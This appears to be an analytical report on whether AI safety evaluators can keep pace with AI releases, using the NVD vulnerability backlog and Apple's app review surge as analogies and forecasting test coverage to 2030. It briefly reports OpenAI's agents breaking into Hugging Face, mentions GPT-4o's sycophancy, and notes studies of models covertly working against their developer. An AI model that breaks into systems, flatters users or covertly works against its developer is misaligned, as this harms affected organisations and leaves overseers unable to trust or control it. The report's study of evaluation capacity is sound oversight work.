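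Experts don't have to grade every transcript themselves. For AISI's long scientific tasks, experts write grading guidance that software uses to score answers quickly and cheaply. If experts spend 20 hours on a rubric and the software applies it to 20,000 transcripts, they spend less than four seconds per transcript. The human share of the work can keep shrinking as long as evaluators mostly repeat tests of familiar behaviour. It grows again when models develop new abilities or people use them in new ways, because existing rubrics don't cover these changes.

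Chen and colleagues say unknown failures limit their method, because agents can't improve a score that doesn't exist. They suggest training a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict those of the next. Nobody has shown that this works, and GPT-4o's sycophancy suggests it would be hard. A tool like Bloom could have produced a sycophancy test within days, but someone at OpenAI would first have had to decide that the release needed one.

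## The backlog at the US National Vulnerability Database

In software security, AI already helps people find problems faster than a small team can process them. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is a free public list of security flaws in software and hardware, run by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST tried to analyse every flaw on the list until April 2026. By mid-November, the number of new flaws that year was about twice the total for 2025.

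### What the analysts add

When someone reports a flaw, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program gives it an identifier, such as CVE-2017-0144, so that everybody can be sure they mean the same flaw. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sponsors the programme. The NVD copies each new record automatically within about an hour, and its analysts then "enrich" it with four things:

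- a severity score, calculated under an industry standard
- the type of flaw
- a list of the affected products and versions, in a format that software can read
- links to public sources about the flaw.

The score and the product list take about 80% of the analysts' time, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026). The product list alone takes more than half. The list makes automation possible, because a company's security software can compare it with the programs the company uses and flag any matches. In the month before 7 April 2026, the database had about 300,000 visitors a day. Cloud providers that sell to the US government must use NIST's severity scores, according to *Two Months In* (Bos, 2026).

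Those scores involve much judgement. The inspector general had three specialists score a sample of flaws, with two rating each flaw separately. They gave identical ratings for only 8 of 69 flaws (12%), and an AI model was about as inconsistent. The test was strict, since a difference on any one component counted as a disagreement. NIST replied that its own analysts train for several months and double-check every score.

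### How the queue formed

Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up. They worked for a contractor under an arrangement open only to small businesses, and a larger company bought that contractor in January 2021. NIST knew by July 2022 that it would need a new contractor before February 2024, but it didn't sign the contract until May 2024. CISA had also stopped funding the database, after contributing nearly $3.8 million, about half of the total, in the 2023 financial year. Analysis almost stopped in February 2024. In a notice that month, NIST asked the public to "refrain from requesting timelines on resolution", according to the security company Socket. The new analysts were not fully trained until November.

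The Record's *Inspector general finds NIST mistakes have made vulnerability database ineffective* dates a backlog of 13,000 flaws to February 2024, but the inspector general gives that figure for the start of June. June is more plausible, because a queue that began to form in February would have taken months to grow that long. The backlog exceeded 27,000 flaws by the end of 2025. The inspector general does not give the number of analysts, so their output is the best available measure of capacity.

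NIST had promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. To do that, it needed to process about 6,200 flaws a month, which implies roughly 3,250 from the backlog and 2,950 new ones. It had never processed more than 5,000 in a month. The inspector general estimated that the team could have processed about 5,300 a month if every analyst had been trained and had worked on nothing else. At that pace, NIST would have cleared the backlog by about mid-November if new flaws had kept arriving at the same rate. But NIST also had the analysts answering emails and helping with another programme.

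NIST accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations but called the draft report unfair. It said its laboratory budget had fallen by about $20 million between 2023 and 2024, that the division running the database had asked for more money, and that the backlog had coincided with a surge of flaws linked to AI. The surge explains the backlog much better in 2026 than in 2024, when it is a weak explanation because analysis stopped for lack of a contract.

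In 2025 NIST tried to reduce its workload. In March it finished adapting its systems to use the analysis that CISA had been publishing since May 2024. In April it marked a large group of entries as deferred. It later relabelled these entries "Modified After Enrichment", which suggests that analysts had already processed them once and that NIST was going to stop checking later changes. In June it decided to stop scoring flaws that others had already scored, although analysts still did so in some cases.

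NIST (2026) reports that it analysed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, or about 29% a year. If the previous record dates from 2023, the last year in which the analysts kept up, two years of growth at that rate would have raised submissions by 67%, which exceeds the 45% rise in entries analysed, so the backlog still grew in 2025.

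The backlog probably didn't have to grow in 2025. About 4,000 new flaws arrived each month, and NIST analysed about 3,500. The inspector general estimated that a trained team working only on analysis could handle 5,300 a month, which would have reduced the backlog by over 15,000 during the year.

### The decision of April 2026

Submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were nearly one-third higher than a year earlier. On 15 April NIST announced that it would no longer try to analyse every submission. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there," according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

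Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* (2026) lists the flaws that now get priority:

- those in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used
- those in software that the federal government uses
- those in critical software, which includes operating systems, web browsers, security products and backup systems, as well as some of the components they depend on.

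NIST aims to analyse flaws listed in CISA's catalogue within a day, according to SecurityWeek's *NIST Prioritizes NVD Enrichment for CVEs in CISA KEV, Critical Software* (2026). All other new flaws still appear in the database, but NIST schedules them for analysis only if a user asks by email and it has time. It has also stopped routinely adding a second severity score, and it re-analyses an entry only if it learns of a change that matters.

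NIST applied the same approach to the old backlog, moving every unanalysed entry from before 1 March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled". This removed thousands of entries from the queue without analysing them, so the queue's length became a misleading measure of the database's progress.

Users probably lose little by no longer getting a second severity score. By August 2025 nearly 80% of the organisations that submit flaws were supplying scores themselves, and CISA scored submissions that came without one. NIST officials worried that submitters might be biased, but gave the inspector general no evidence of it. The missing product lists are a bigger loss. CISA stopped making them in December 2024, partly because they took so long, so no other part of the federal government produces them. A company that uses the affected software must now work out for itself which products each flaw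 affects, or buy the data. Thousands of companies may therefore repeat work that one analyst used to do for all of them.

### What has happened since

Bos examined the first two months, from 15 April to 15 June, when the CVE Program published 13,441 flaws and NIST prioritised 8,342 of them (62%). NIST analysed 6,759, which is 81% of the priority group and half of the new flaws, though some of the later entries had been in the queue for only a few days. In 2025, the number of analyses equalled about 87% of the number of new entries. Bos's post appeared on the site of a company that sells this kind of analysis, which gives Bos a reason to stress the gaps, but the counts come from public records.

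The median time to analysis fell from more than 10 days in January to just under 2 days in June. Bos warns that this makes NIST look faster than it is, because the median includes only finished entries. If analysts finish the easy entries first, the median leaves out the difficult ones until they are done.

The number of new flaws then rose far above what NIST had planned for.

| Period | New flaws per month | Analysed per month |
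|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| Mid-April to mid-June 2026 | 6,700 | 3,400 |
| August 2026 | 10,700 | not known |
| September to mid-November 2026 | about 16,000 | not known |

*Rounded. The 3,400 covers only flaws published in the same two months, so NIST's total output was probably higher.*

The August figure comes from Google, as reported by Greig (2026) in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. The last row compares two public counts. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks flaws and attacks, had 57,883 for the first eight months. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 by 14 November, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *100.000 CVEs*. The two sites may count slightly differently, but that could hardly explain a gap of about 40,000.

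If 62% of new flaws still qualify for priority under NIST's rules, that is now about 9,900 a month, nearly twice the most NIST had processed in any month through the end of 2025. A second backlog has therefore probably formed among the flaws NIST considers most important. To bring the number that qualify back to 5,000 a month by tightening its rules, NIST would have to prioritize only about 31% of new flaws.

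None of the forecasts made early in the year came close to the actual number of new flaws. FIRST, an association of security response teams, predicted about 50,000 for 2026, Jerry Gamblin of Cisco predicted 70,135, and the inspector general expected more than 60,000. FIRST later raised its forecast, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), but the actual number passed the revised forecast within months.

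### How much of the surge comes from AI

Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck told The Register that AI-assisted searching drives "a majority of what we're seeing", though this is an informed judgement and not a count. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations a powerful model to look for flaws, but VulnCheck could credit only 442 flaws to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total. Cornelißen attributes the rest of the AI-driven rise to many researchers and companies using AI tools.

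If submissions had grown by their usual 29%, 2026 would have ended with about 62,000 new flaws. By mid-November the total was already more than 35,000 higher, and that excess made up over a third of all submissions. AI could account for most of the excess, and it must also have found some of the flaws that people would otherwise have found by hand. AI may therefore have found a majority of the new flaws, but the trend alone doesn't prove it.

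Software companies' own figures also point to AI as a cause. Oracle fixed 1,449 flaws in its July update, compared with 309 a year before, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions other causes, such as organisations clearing their own backlogs of unpublished flaws and open-source projects getting sustained attention for the first time. The CVE Program has also allowed more organisations to issue identifiers, which raises the count even if nobody finds more flaws.

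AI also increases the work each flaw requires. Booth said the new discovery tools had increased the number of product names his team has to handle, and naming products was already the slowest part of the job.

### Does it matter if most flaws are never exploited?

The best defence of NIST's decision is that attackers use very few of the flaws on the list, so analysing every flaw wastes most of the analysts' time. VulnCheck puts the share attackers use at about 1.4%, or 1,363 flaws so far in 2026, and says it has stayed stable as the total has grown.

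The percentage of published flaws that are exploited is less reliable than it looks. Zero Day Clock does not calculate it, because the published count rises whenever more organisations can issue identifiers. Catalogues also differ in what they include. Google counted only 141 exploited flaws from January to August, against 127 in all of 2025. Even a stable percentage of a total that has doubled means twice as many exploited flaws.

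A harder problem for NIST is that nobody knows in advance which flaws will be in the 1.4%. CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue only after an attacker has used it, and NIST acknowledges that its own criteria "may not catch every potentially high-impact CVE". NIST left 5,099 flaws unscheduled in the two months that Bos studied. At the average rate, attackers would eventually exploit about 71 of them. The true number is probably lower, because NIST's rules give priority to widely used software, but it is unlikely to be zero. NIST moves a flaw to the front of the queue once CISA lists it, so the main loss is the time before that. VulnCheck found that this time is getting shorter, with the median gap between publication and first exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

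NIST already claimed to prioritize exploited flaws while the backlog was growing, but it had set no deadline for them. The inspector general, who considered one working day reasonable, examined 226 such flaws from February 2024 to December 2025 and found that NIST had missed that target for 34% of them.

I would still defend the decision itself.

By late 2026, even the full 5,300 analyses a month would have covered only a third of new flaws. Analyzing the flaws in order of arrival would have left more of the dangerous ones waiting.

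### What carries over to AI testing

A short interruption can do lasting damage. NIST went about three months without a contract and nine months without a fully trained team, and it never cleared the resulting backlog. AISI's 2026 pause in cyber testing lasted about as long as the contract gap. An evaluator that depends on one contractor or one secure site runs the same risk.

The database also shows that AI can increase the work before it increases the capacity to do it. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST did not ask the public for ideas on automating the database until August 2026, with replies due by 13 October. Monthly vulnerability disclosures had already doubled by then.

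Passing work back to the people who report flaws helps only if they do it well. Some software companies tried to supply their own product lists, but even large ones struggled with NIST's format, and analysts had to redo the entries. AI evaluators who rely on developers' own test results could have the same problem unless both sides agree on a format first.

The comparison is weakest when it comes to the work itself. An NVD analyst uses public information to describe a flaw that somebody else has found. An AI evaluator has to search for problems that may not exist, often needs the developer's permission, and can't be sure when to stop. That is partly why NIST's contractors could process 42,000 entries in a year while AISI tested about 16 models. Readers of an unanalysed NVD entry also still learn that a flaw exists, whereas users of an untested AI system get no warning. The 1.4% figure has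 no equivalent for AI systems because nobody keeps a comparable catalogue of which untested systems went on to cause harm.

In some ways AI evaluators have more in common with the researchers who look for software flaws. AI has made those researchers far more productive, and there are now too few people to confirm and fix what they find. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received so many reports that in October 2026 they stopped handling minor flaws in private. Over 90% of the reports in recent years had been below the "high" severity level. These now go on a public page, where more people can help assess and fix them, and only the serious ones stay confidential until there is a fix. AI developers could face a similar problem if automated tools such as Petri produce more worrying transcripts than their staff can investigate.

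## App store review under a surge of submissions

Apple must approve every app before it appears in the App Store, whereas NIST's analysts could not keep a flaw out of public view while it waited in their queue. When Apple's reviewers fall behind, developers wait longer or reviewers spend less time on each app. Apple's own figures suggest that both have happened since early 2026, as AI coding tools have put the system under heavy strain.

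### From submission to removal

When a developer uploads an app or update, it waits until a reviewer is free. Software examines it before the reviewer does. An Apple executive described the software stage in 2021, when the games company Epic challenged Apple's control of the store in court. Apfelpatient reported that the software inspects the code, runs it, looks for functions that Apple reserves for itself and compares the app with existing ones to catch copies. Every app and update goes through both stages, according to Apple's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025), a report required by EU law.

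A reviewer who finds a problem rejects the submission and names the rule it breaks. The developer can fix the problem and resubmit, or appeal to a board of senior reviewers who take a fresh look at the app, according to MacRumors (2021). Developers appeal fewer than 1% of rejections, according to iMore's *Apple says less than 1% of app rejections appealed by developers*. Apple's *App Review* attributes over 40% of unresolved issues to unfinished apps, such as apps that crash or contain placeholder text.

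Apple's software scans published apps for malware and changes in behaviour, and a person decides whether to remove any app it flags. According to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions in 2025 and rejected 2,093,244 of them (23%). It also removed 166,899 published apps, including 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 in a clean-up of outdated apps. Developers appealed 26,305 removals and won 423.

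### How large the surge is

The number of new apps added to the App Store each year fell by 46% between 2016 and 2024, then rose by 30% in 2025 to nearly 600,000, according to 9to5Mac's *App Store sees 84% surge in new apps*. AppleInsider reported 235,800 new apps in the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. TechSpot (2026) reported almost 560,000 for the first half, which implies about 324,000 in the second quarter. The figures come from the research firm Sensor Tower. Its analyst linked the rise to AI coding tools because of its timing, but nobody knows how many of the apps were written by AI. Users have shown little interest in the new apps so far, with downloads up only 2% in 2026.

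The number of submissions is much larger because it includes updates and repeat attempts after a rejection. Apple received about 5 million a year in the late 2010s, or roughly 100,000 a week. The weekly average was nearly 150,000 in 2024, according to Apple (2025), and about 175,000 in 2025. In April 2026 Apple reported over 200,000 a week for the previous 12 weeks. By October the weekly figure was 378,000, according to Mobilegamer.biz's *App Store review times are being dragged down by a flood* (2026).

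New apps are a minority of submissions but account for most rejections. In 2025 Apple rejected over 1.2 million new app submissions and nearly 800,000 updates, according to its *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026). If about 600,000 new apps were approved, Apple made roughly 1.8 million decisions on new apps and rejected two-thirds of them, compared with 11% of the 7.3 million updates. Many of the rejected new apps were probably approved on a later attempt. Even so, a surge in new apps adds more of the submissions most likely to need a second review.

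### A day and a half, or a month?

In April Apple denied that reviews were getting slower, saying they took 1.5 days on average and that it finished 90% within 48 hours. In October the average was still 1.5 days, although the number of submissions had nearly doubled.

Many developers, however, report long waits. The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back* reported waits of seven to 30 days or more in March, mostly before a reviewer had opened the app. A LowCode Agency blog post (2026) gives the same range, based on developers' reports rather than a measured sample. In October several games studios told Mobilegamer.biz that approvals were taking weeks.

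Apple's average and the developers' complaints can both be accurate, because the average mostly reflects updates. Apple has given priority to updates of existing apps, and it says minor ones take 14 hours. If 80% of submissions were minor updates, a rough estimate based on the 2025 figures, the other 20% would have to average just over five days for the overall average to be 1.5 days. The 90% figure also excludes a tenth of the 378,000 weekly submissions, and long waits among those 37,800 could account for the many complaints on Apple's forums.

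Rejections also make the process longer than Apple's average implies. On Apple's *App Review* forum, the developer of EDM Hype described submitting the app around 11 October, receiving a rejection on 27 October and resubmitting the same day. The developer was still waiting on 5 November, a week after Apple had agreed to speed up the review. An average per submission would count this wait of more than three weeks as two shorter ones.

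Priority for updates doesn't help everyone. In the July thread *6 days in "Waiting for Review"* (2026), a developer whose app had been in the store for over ten years reported waiting more than a month for approval of a critical bug fix. People post on these forums because something has gone wrong, so their waits are not typical. But the review times Apple promises have slipped too. According to its website, 90% of submissions are reviewed in under 24 hours, while a confirmation email quoted in *App Stuck Waiting Review (routine update)* (2026) puts the figures at 50% within 24 hours and over 90% within 48.

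### About four minutes per submission

Apple doesn't publish how long its reviewers spend on each app, but its staffing figures allow a rough estimate. Apple's witness at the Epic trial said that over 500 people reviewed about 100,000 apps a week. Apple reported 596 content moderation staff for the App Store in mid-2025. A year later it had 687, including 77 contractors, according to PPC Land.

The estimates below assume that all of these people review apps for 35 hours a week and that one person handles each submission.

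| Period | Submissions per week | Staff | Submissions per person per day | Minutes per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around 2021 | 100,000 | 500 | 40 | 10.5 |
| 2025 | 175,000 | 596 | 59 | 7.2 |
| Autumn 2026 | 378,000 | 687 | 110 | 3.8 |

*Staff and submission figures from Apple, rounded. The last two columns are illustrative calculations.*

The estimate for 2026 could be wrong in either direction. The 687 staff include people who deal with advertisements, fraud and intellectual property disputes, so reviewers may have less time than the table shows. But the EU figure is for moderation of published content, which Apple treats as separate from review before release, so Apple may have left out some reviewers. It may also have hired more since June. Even with twice as many staff, each submission would get less than eight minutes. To restore the 10.5 minutes of 2021, Apple would need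 about 1,890 reviewers.

The fall in human time per submission is more certain than the exact number of minutes. Reported staff grew by 15% in a year, while weekly submissions in autumn 2026 were more than double the 2025 average. Apple kept its average wait at a day and a half largely by spending less human time on each submission.

### What the software does, and what gets past it

App review can take less human time without getting worse. Apple uses AI to spot malicious patterns, compare apps and flag suspicious changes in updates, so reviewers can focus on the submissions most likely to be harmful. It said in April that a person still reviewed every submission, and in October that it had expanded its use of automation and added safeguards against developers who resubmit an app without fixing the problem.

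Some studios think the automation makes mistakes. One told Mobilegamer.biz that some rejections seemed automated and rested on false conclusions, and that games were flagged as copies because of generic mechanics or visual style. It is hard to know how common such errors are. PPC Land reports that Apple declines to publish accuracy figures for its store moderation tools because, Apple says, people make the final decisions. That argument is weak if a reviewer has only about four minutes, because they will often have to rely on what the software flagged.

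Apple's rejection rate has also fallen, from 36% in 2019 to about 25% in 2024 and 23% in 2025. Reviewers may be missing more problems, but it may also be that developers are submitting better apps or that routine updates make up more of the total. To find out, Apple could secretly send its reviewers apps with known faults, much as Bloom was tested with planted traits.

Some harmful apps pass review. In 2025 Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed as something harmless, such as a puzzle or a calculator, and were then changed to commit fraud. *The App Store review process needs fixing* (Friedman, 2026) links to other scams that reached the store, including a fake version of the password manager LastPass. Apps that Apple later removed were downloaded about 260 million times in the first half of 2026, according to the EU filing described by PPC Land. Some of those apps may have been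 merely outdated, so the figure may overstate the harm.

A longer review would not have caught all the frauds. Friedman points out that many apps load their content and features from a server the developer controls, so an app can behave differently the day after approval. Apple bans apps from downloading code that changes their features, and in March 2026 it removed Anything, an app that let people build small tools by describing them. Developers of AI systems face no comparable ban on changing a system after its evaluation.

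### The effect of a compulsory gate

Every new version must pass through Apple's review queue before release, so Apple knows exactly how many reviews are due. It can also limit submissions by refusing repeats and closing the accounts of abusive developers, as it did to 193,035 accounts in 2025. It could also charge for reviews. In *The App Store Review Process Needs Fixing*, Tsai (2026) quotes Phillip Shoemaker, a former head of app review, who predicts that Apple will do so, with perhaps four free updates per app each year.

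Apple also has the money and a motive to review submissions quickly. It takes 15% to 30% of what users spend on digital goods and subscriptions in apps, so delaying an app can delay Apple's income too. If Apple had kept reviewing 200,000 submissions a week while 378,000 arrived, the backlog would have grown by more than two million in 12 weeks. At the reported average wait of 1.5 days, only about 81,000 submissions are in the queue at any time (378,000 × 1.5 ÷ 7). NIST's database is free, so it earns no commission that could fund a similar increase in capacity.

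Google Play, the main store for Android apps, seems to have avoided the delays. One studio said Google had approved five of its apps within 24 hours, while Apple had kept all five waiting for over a week. But without knowing how many submissions Google receives or how many harmful apps it lets through, we cannot tell whether it reviews apps more efficiently or just less carefully.

App review can also hold an honest developer's security fix in the same queue as thousands of unwanted apps, leaving users exposed in the meantime. Friedman suggests a programme for trusted developers, and MacStories' *Raising the Gates Is Not the Way to Improve the App Store* describes a similar proposal to review proven developers' updates after release. This would free reviewers for riskier apps, but it would also make trusted developers' accounts valuable for criminals to steal or buy.

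AI evaluators have almost none of Apple's advantages. Developers don't need approval from AISI, CAISI or the European Commission before they release a model. When evaluators fall behind, developers usually release the untested system anyway. Since developers aren't stuck in a queue, they don't complain about delays, and evaluators lack the pressure that has pushed Apple to process more submissions.

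Apple earns more commission when more apps succeed, but AI evaluators' funding doesn't rise with the number of systems. Evaluators also have less room to speed up by testing less thoroughly. An app reviewer can see within minutes that an app crashes or lacks a privacy policy, but a model's single attempt at a cyber range can take many hours. And Apple can remove a bad app from its store, while nobody can recall an open-weight model from the computers of people who have downloaded it.

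Requiring evaluation before release would not create the missing capacity. In the earlier invented example, evaluators completed 152 of the 800 evaluations due in year 3. Under such a requirement, either the other 648 systems and updates would have stayed off the market, or evaluators would have had to approve all 800 after about a week's work on each instead of six. Apple's experience suggests that the pressure to shorten evaluations would be strong.

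## A forecast to 2030, and which shortage comes first

A legal duty to test AI systems before release would work only if there were enough evaluators. Nobody appears to have published a forecast of how many there will be. The closest figures come from the UK government, which counted 524 British firms selling AI assurance, a broad trade in checking AI systems that includes safety testing. They had about 12,572 employees and £1.01 billion in revenue. The government thought the market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035, which implies growth of roughly 20% a year. The number of specialised firms has risen much faster, from 17 to 84 in about two years, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But revenue doesn't measure how many systems were tested, and the firm counts don't separate firms that check paperwork from those that test models by attacking them.

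A forecast of coverage therefore needs separate growth rates for systems, staff, automation and computing. Some of these rates have been measured, but others are little better than guesses.

### The assumptions

This forecast defines a thorough evaluation of one frontier model and its updates over a year as about 400 staff-weeks of work. The figure is based on agreements OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is about 100 staff-weeks, spent mainly on studying whether models could covertly work against their developer. Four teams of that size would use about 400 staff-weeks.

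At $250,000 per staff-year, 400 staff-weeks would cost about $2.3 million. *Frontier AI Auditing* roughly estimates that a multi-month audit costs $1 million or more and continuous access several million dollars a year, so the standard is demanding but not excessive. The computing standard is 500 long attempts per model, with ten attempts at each of ten tasks in each of five areas of risk. These would cost $84,000 if each attempt cost $168, as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's cyber range did. An ordinary product gets a much lighter test of six staff-weeks and up to $3,000 of computing.

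| Assumption | Central value | Range | Effect on 2030 coverage | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New frontier models per year | 15, flat | 6 to 35 | 5.8 times | Kumar and Manning |
| New models above 10^25 FLOP per year | 32 in 2026, 48 in 2028, 64 in 2030 | About a third of that range's top to its top | 3 times | Kumar and Manning, extended to 2030 |
| Agents and products in use | 10,000 in 2026, doubling yearly | Growth of 50% to 150% a year | 7.7 times | Guess |
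| Independent evaluators | 300 in 2026, growing 35% a year | 20% to 80% a year | 5.1 times | Past growth at AISI, UK market projection |
| Output per evaluator, thanks to AI | 4 times higher by 2030 | 1.5 to 10 times | 6.7 times | Judgement |
| Staff work per evaluation | 4 times higher by 2030 | 2 to 8 times | 4 times | Guess |
| Evaluators' computing money | $30 million in 2026, doubling yearly | Growth of 50% to 120% a year | 4.6 times | Guess |
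| Computing cost per thorough evaluation | $84,000 in 2026, growing 4.6-fold a year | 3.5- to 5.9-fold | 8.1 times | AISI's token estimates |

*The author's assumptions. The fourth column divides coverage at the favourable end of the range by coverage at the unfavourable end, for the systems and resource concerned.*

In the median forecast from Kumar and Manning, the number of new models above 10^25 FLOP rises by eight each year until 2028, and the table extends that pattern to 2030. Their figures exclude unreleased models and modified versions, so both model counts may be too low.

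AISI, METR and the EU AI Office's safety unit together have about 165 technical staff. The figure of 300 allows for CAISI, Apollo and other testing organisations whose staff numbers are less clear. Each evaluator spends half of a 44-week working year on testing. The computing budget per evaluator is $100,000 in 2026 and about $480,000 in 2030, slightly less than the median OpenAI researcher's yearly use at October 2026 rates.

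The product count is the least reliable number in this forecast. One directory listed over 600 agentic systems in 2025, but it could not include most of the agents that companies build for themselves. The number of new apps in Apple's store grew by 84% in a year, so annual doubling is plausible for products built with the same coding tools.

### Staff and computing for each system

The next table shows the best case for each group of systems, in which all evaluators spend all their time and computing budget on that group. These best cases can't all happen at once.

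| Systems | Year | Number due a test | Evaluators per system | Computing money per system | Coverage allowed by staff | Coverage allowed by computing money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models | 2026 | 15 | 20 | $2 million | 100% | 100% |
| | 2028 | 15 | 36 | $8 million | 100% | 100% |
| | 2030 | 15 | 66 | $32 million | 100% | 85% |
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 2026 | 32 | 9 | $940,000 | 52% | 100% |
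| | 2028 | 48 | 11 | $2.5 million | 63% | 100% |
| | 2030 | 64 | 16 | $7.5 million | 86% | 20% |
| Agents and products | 2026 | 10,000 | 0.03 | $3,000 | 11% | 100% |
| | 2028 | 40,000 | 0.014 | $3,000 | 5% | 100% |
| | 2030 | 160,000 | 0.006 | $3,000 | 2% | 100% |

*The author's estimates for the end of each year, rounded. Coverage is measured against the thorough standard for models and the light one for products.*

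Nearly every leading model will probably get some outside test in the coming years, since AISI alone already tests about as many models a year as developers release near the frontier. It is also natural to guess that each test will become shallower and that most products will not be tested.

The second part needs correcting because the number of evaluators available per frontier model rises from 20 to 66, so a shortage of people is not the main reason these models get shallow tests. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight actually achieved, which can be lower because of cost or negligence. In testing, limited access also keeps achieved oversight below capacity. By a generous count, two of the 15 frontier models of 2026 (13%) are getting something close to a thorough evaluation, one at OpenAI and one at Anthropic,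 although on paper there are enough staff to cover all 15.

Even a serious incident has not guaranteed outside investigators deep access. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026). Together they worked 18 person-days, less than 1% of the 400 staff-weeks in the standard.

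The third part of the guess, that most products get no test, would still hold in 2030 under a much more generous estimate of staff. If a tenth of Britain's assurance workers tested AI products by hand, they and the 300 evaluators could cover 57% of the 10,000 products in 2026. Researchers found third-party tests for a far smaller share of prominent agents, three in 30, so either the true number of products is much higher or most assurance firms do other work. If the British workforce then grew by 20% a year while the number of products doubled every year, coverage would fall to about 8% by 2030.

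### Three scenarios

In the first scenario, the number of evaluators grows by 45% a year, but AI raises each one's output only 1.5-fold by 2030. In the second, staff growth stays at 35% a year and AI raises each evaluator's output tenfold. In the third, staff and computing budgets stay flat while twice as many systems need testing in 2030 as in the central forecast. All other assumptions match the central forecast.

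| 2030 | Frontier models: staff / computing | Models above 10^25 FLOP: staff / computing | Products: staff | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast | 100% / 85% | 86% / 20% | 2% | |
| Hiring continues, automation helps little | 100% / 85% | 43% / 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Automation multiplies output | 100% / 85% | 100% / 20% | 6% | 45% |
| Budgets stall, releases speed up | 55% / 3% | 13% / under 1% | under 1% | 20% |

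*The author's estimates of the coverage that each resource would allow. The remaining 15% is for combinations that fit none of the three.*

Automation barely helps with testing models once the computing budget is the limit, and AI evaluators would use up some of that budget. It helps more with testing products, but not nearly enough. To give even a light test to half of all products in 2030, the same staff would need about 88 times their present output, which would require AI to do almost 99% of the work.

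Recent evidence also suggests that such gains may not come soon. In METR's latest tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A tenfold gain by 2030 still seems more likely than not to be technically feasible, because four years is a long time at the current rate of progress. The forecast is 45% because evaluators may not be able to afford it.

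Faster AI research could bring about the third scenario. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If releases also doubled and budgets stalled, the available money would pay for only 3% of the computing needed to test frontier models. Evaluators would probably still test every model, but with far smaller token budgets.

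The forecast for frontier models depends most on how fast the computing cost per evaluation grows. If it grows 3.5-fold a year, a thorough evaluation would cost $12.6 million in computing by 2030, and evaluators could easily cover every frontier model. If it grows 5.9-fold a year, an evaluation would cost about $100 million, and they could cover 31%. For products, the number of systems matters most. Access has a smaller maximum effect, but an immediate one. If every developer gave evaluators as much access as OpenAI and Anthropic have, thorough coverage of frontier models could rise from 13% towards 100% without new hiring.

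### How forecasts of AI have erred

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records in predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but still underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, but a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have had a good forecast.

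Past forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, AI researchers' median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

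Todd attributes the errors partly to forecasting a rate between an old, slower trend and a newer, faster one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar mistake. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon at a 50% success rate would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, that horizon had risen from about five hours to about 12. Epoch AI found that median forecasts for 2025 were mostly close but underestimated progress on Cybench, a hacking test, by 20 percentage points. That exception matters because much safety testing concerns hacking.

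Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, included many measurable predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure later revised to about 75%. Benchmarks can also overstate how well AI systems do practical work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times those OpenAI measured on its own research tasks, and 41 times Google's.

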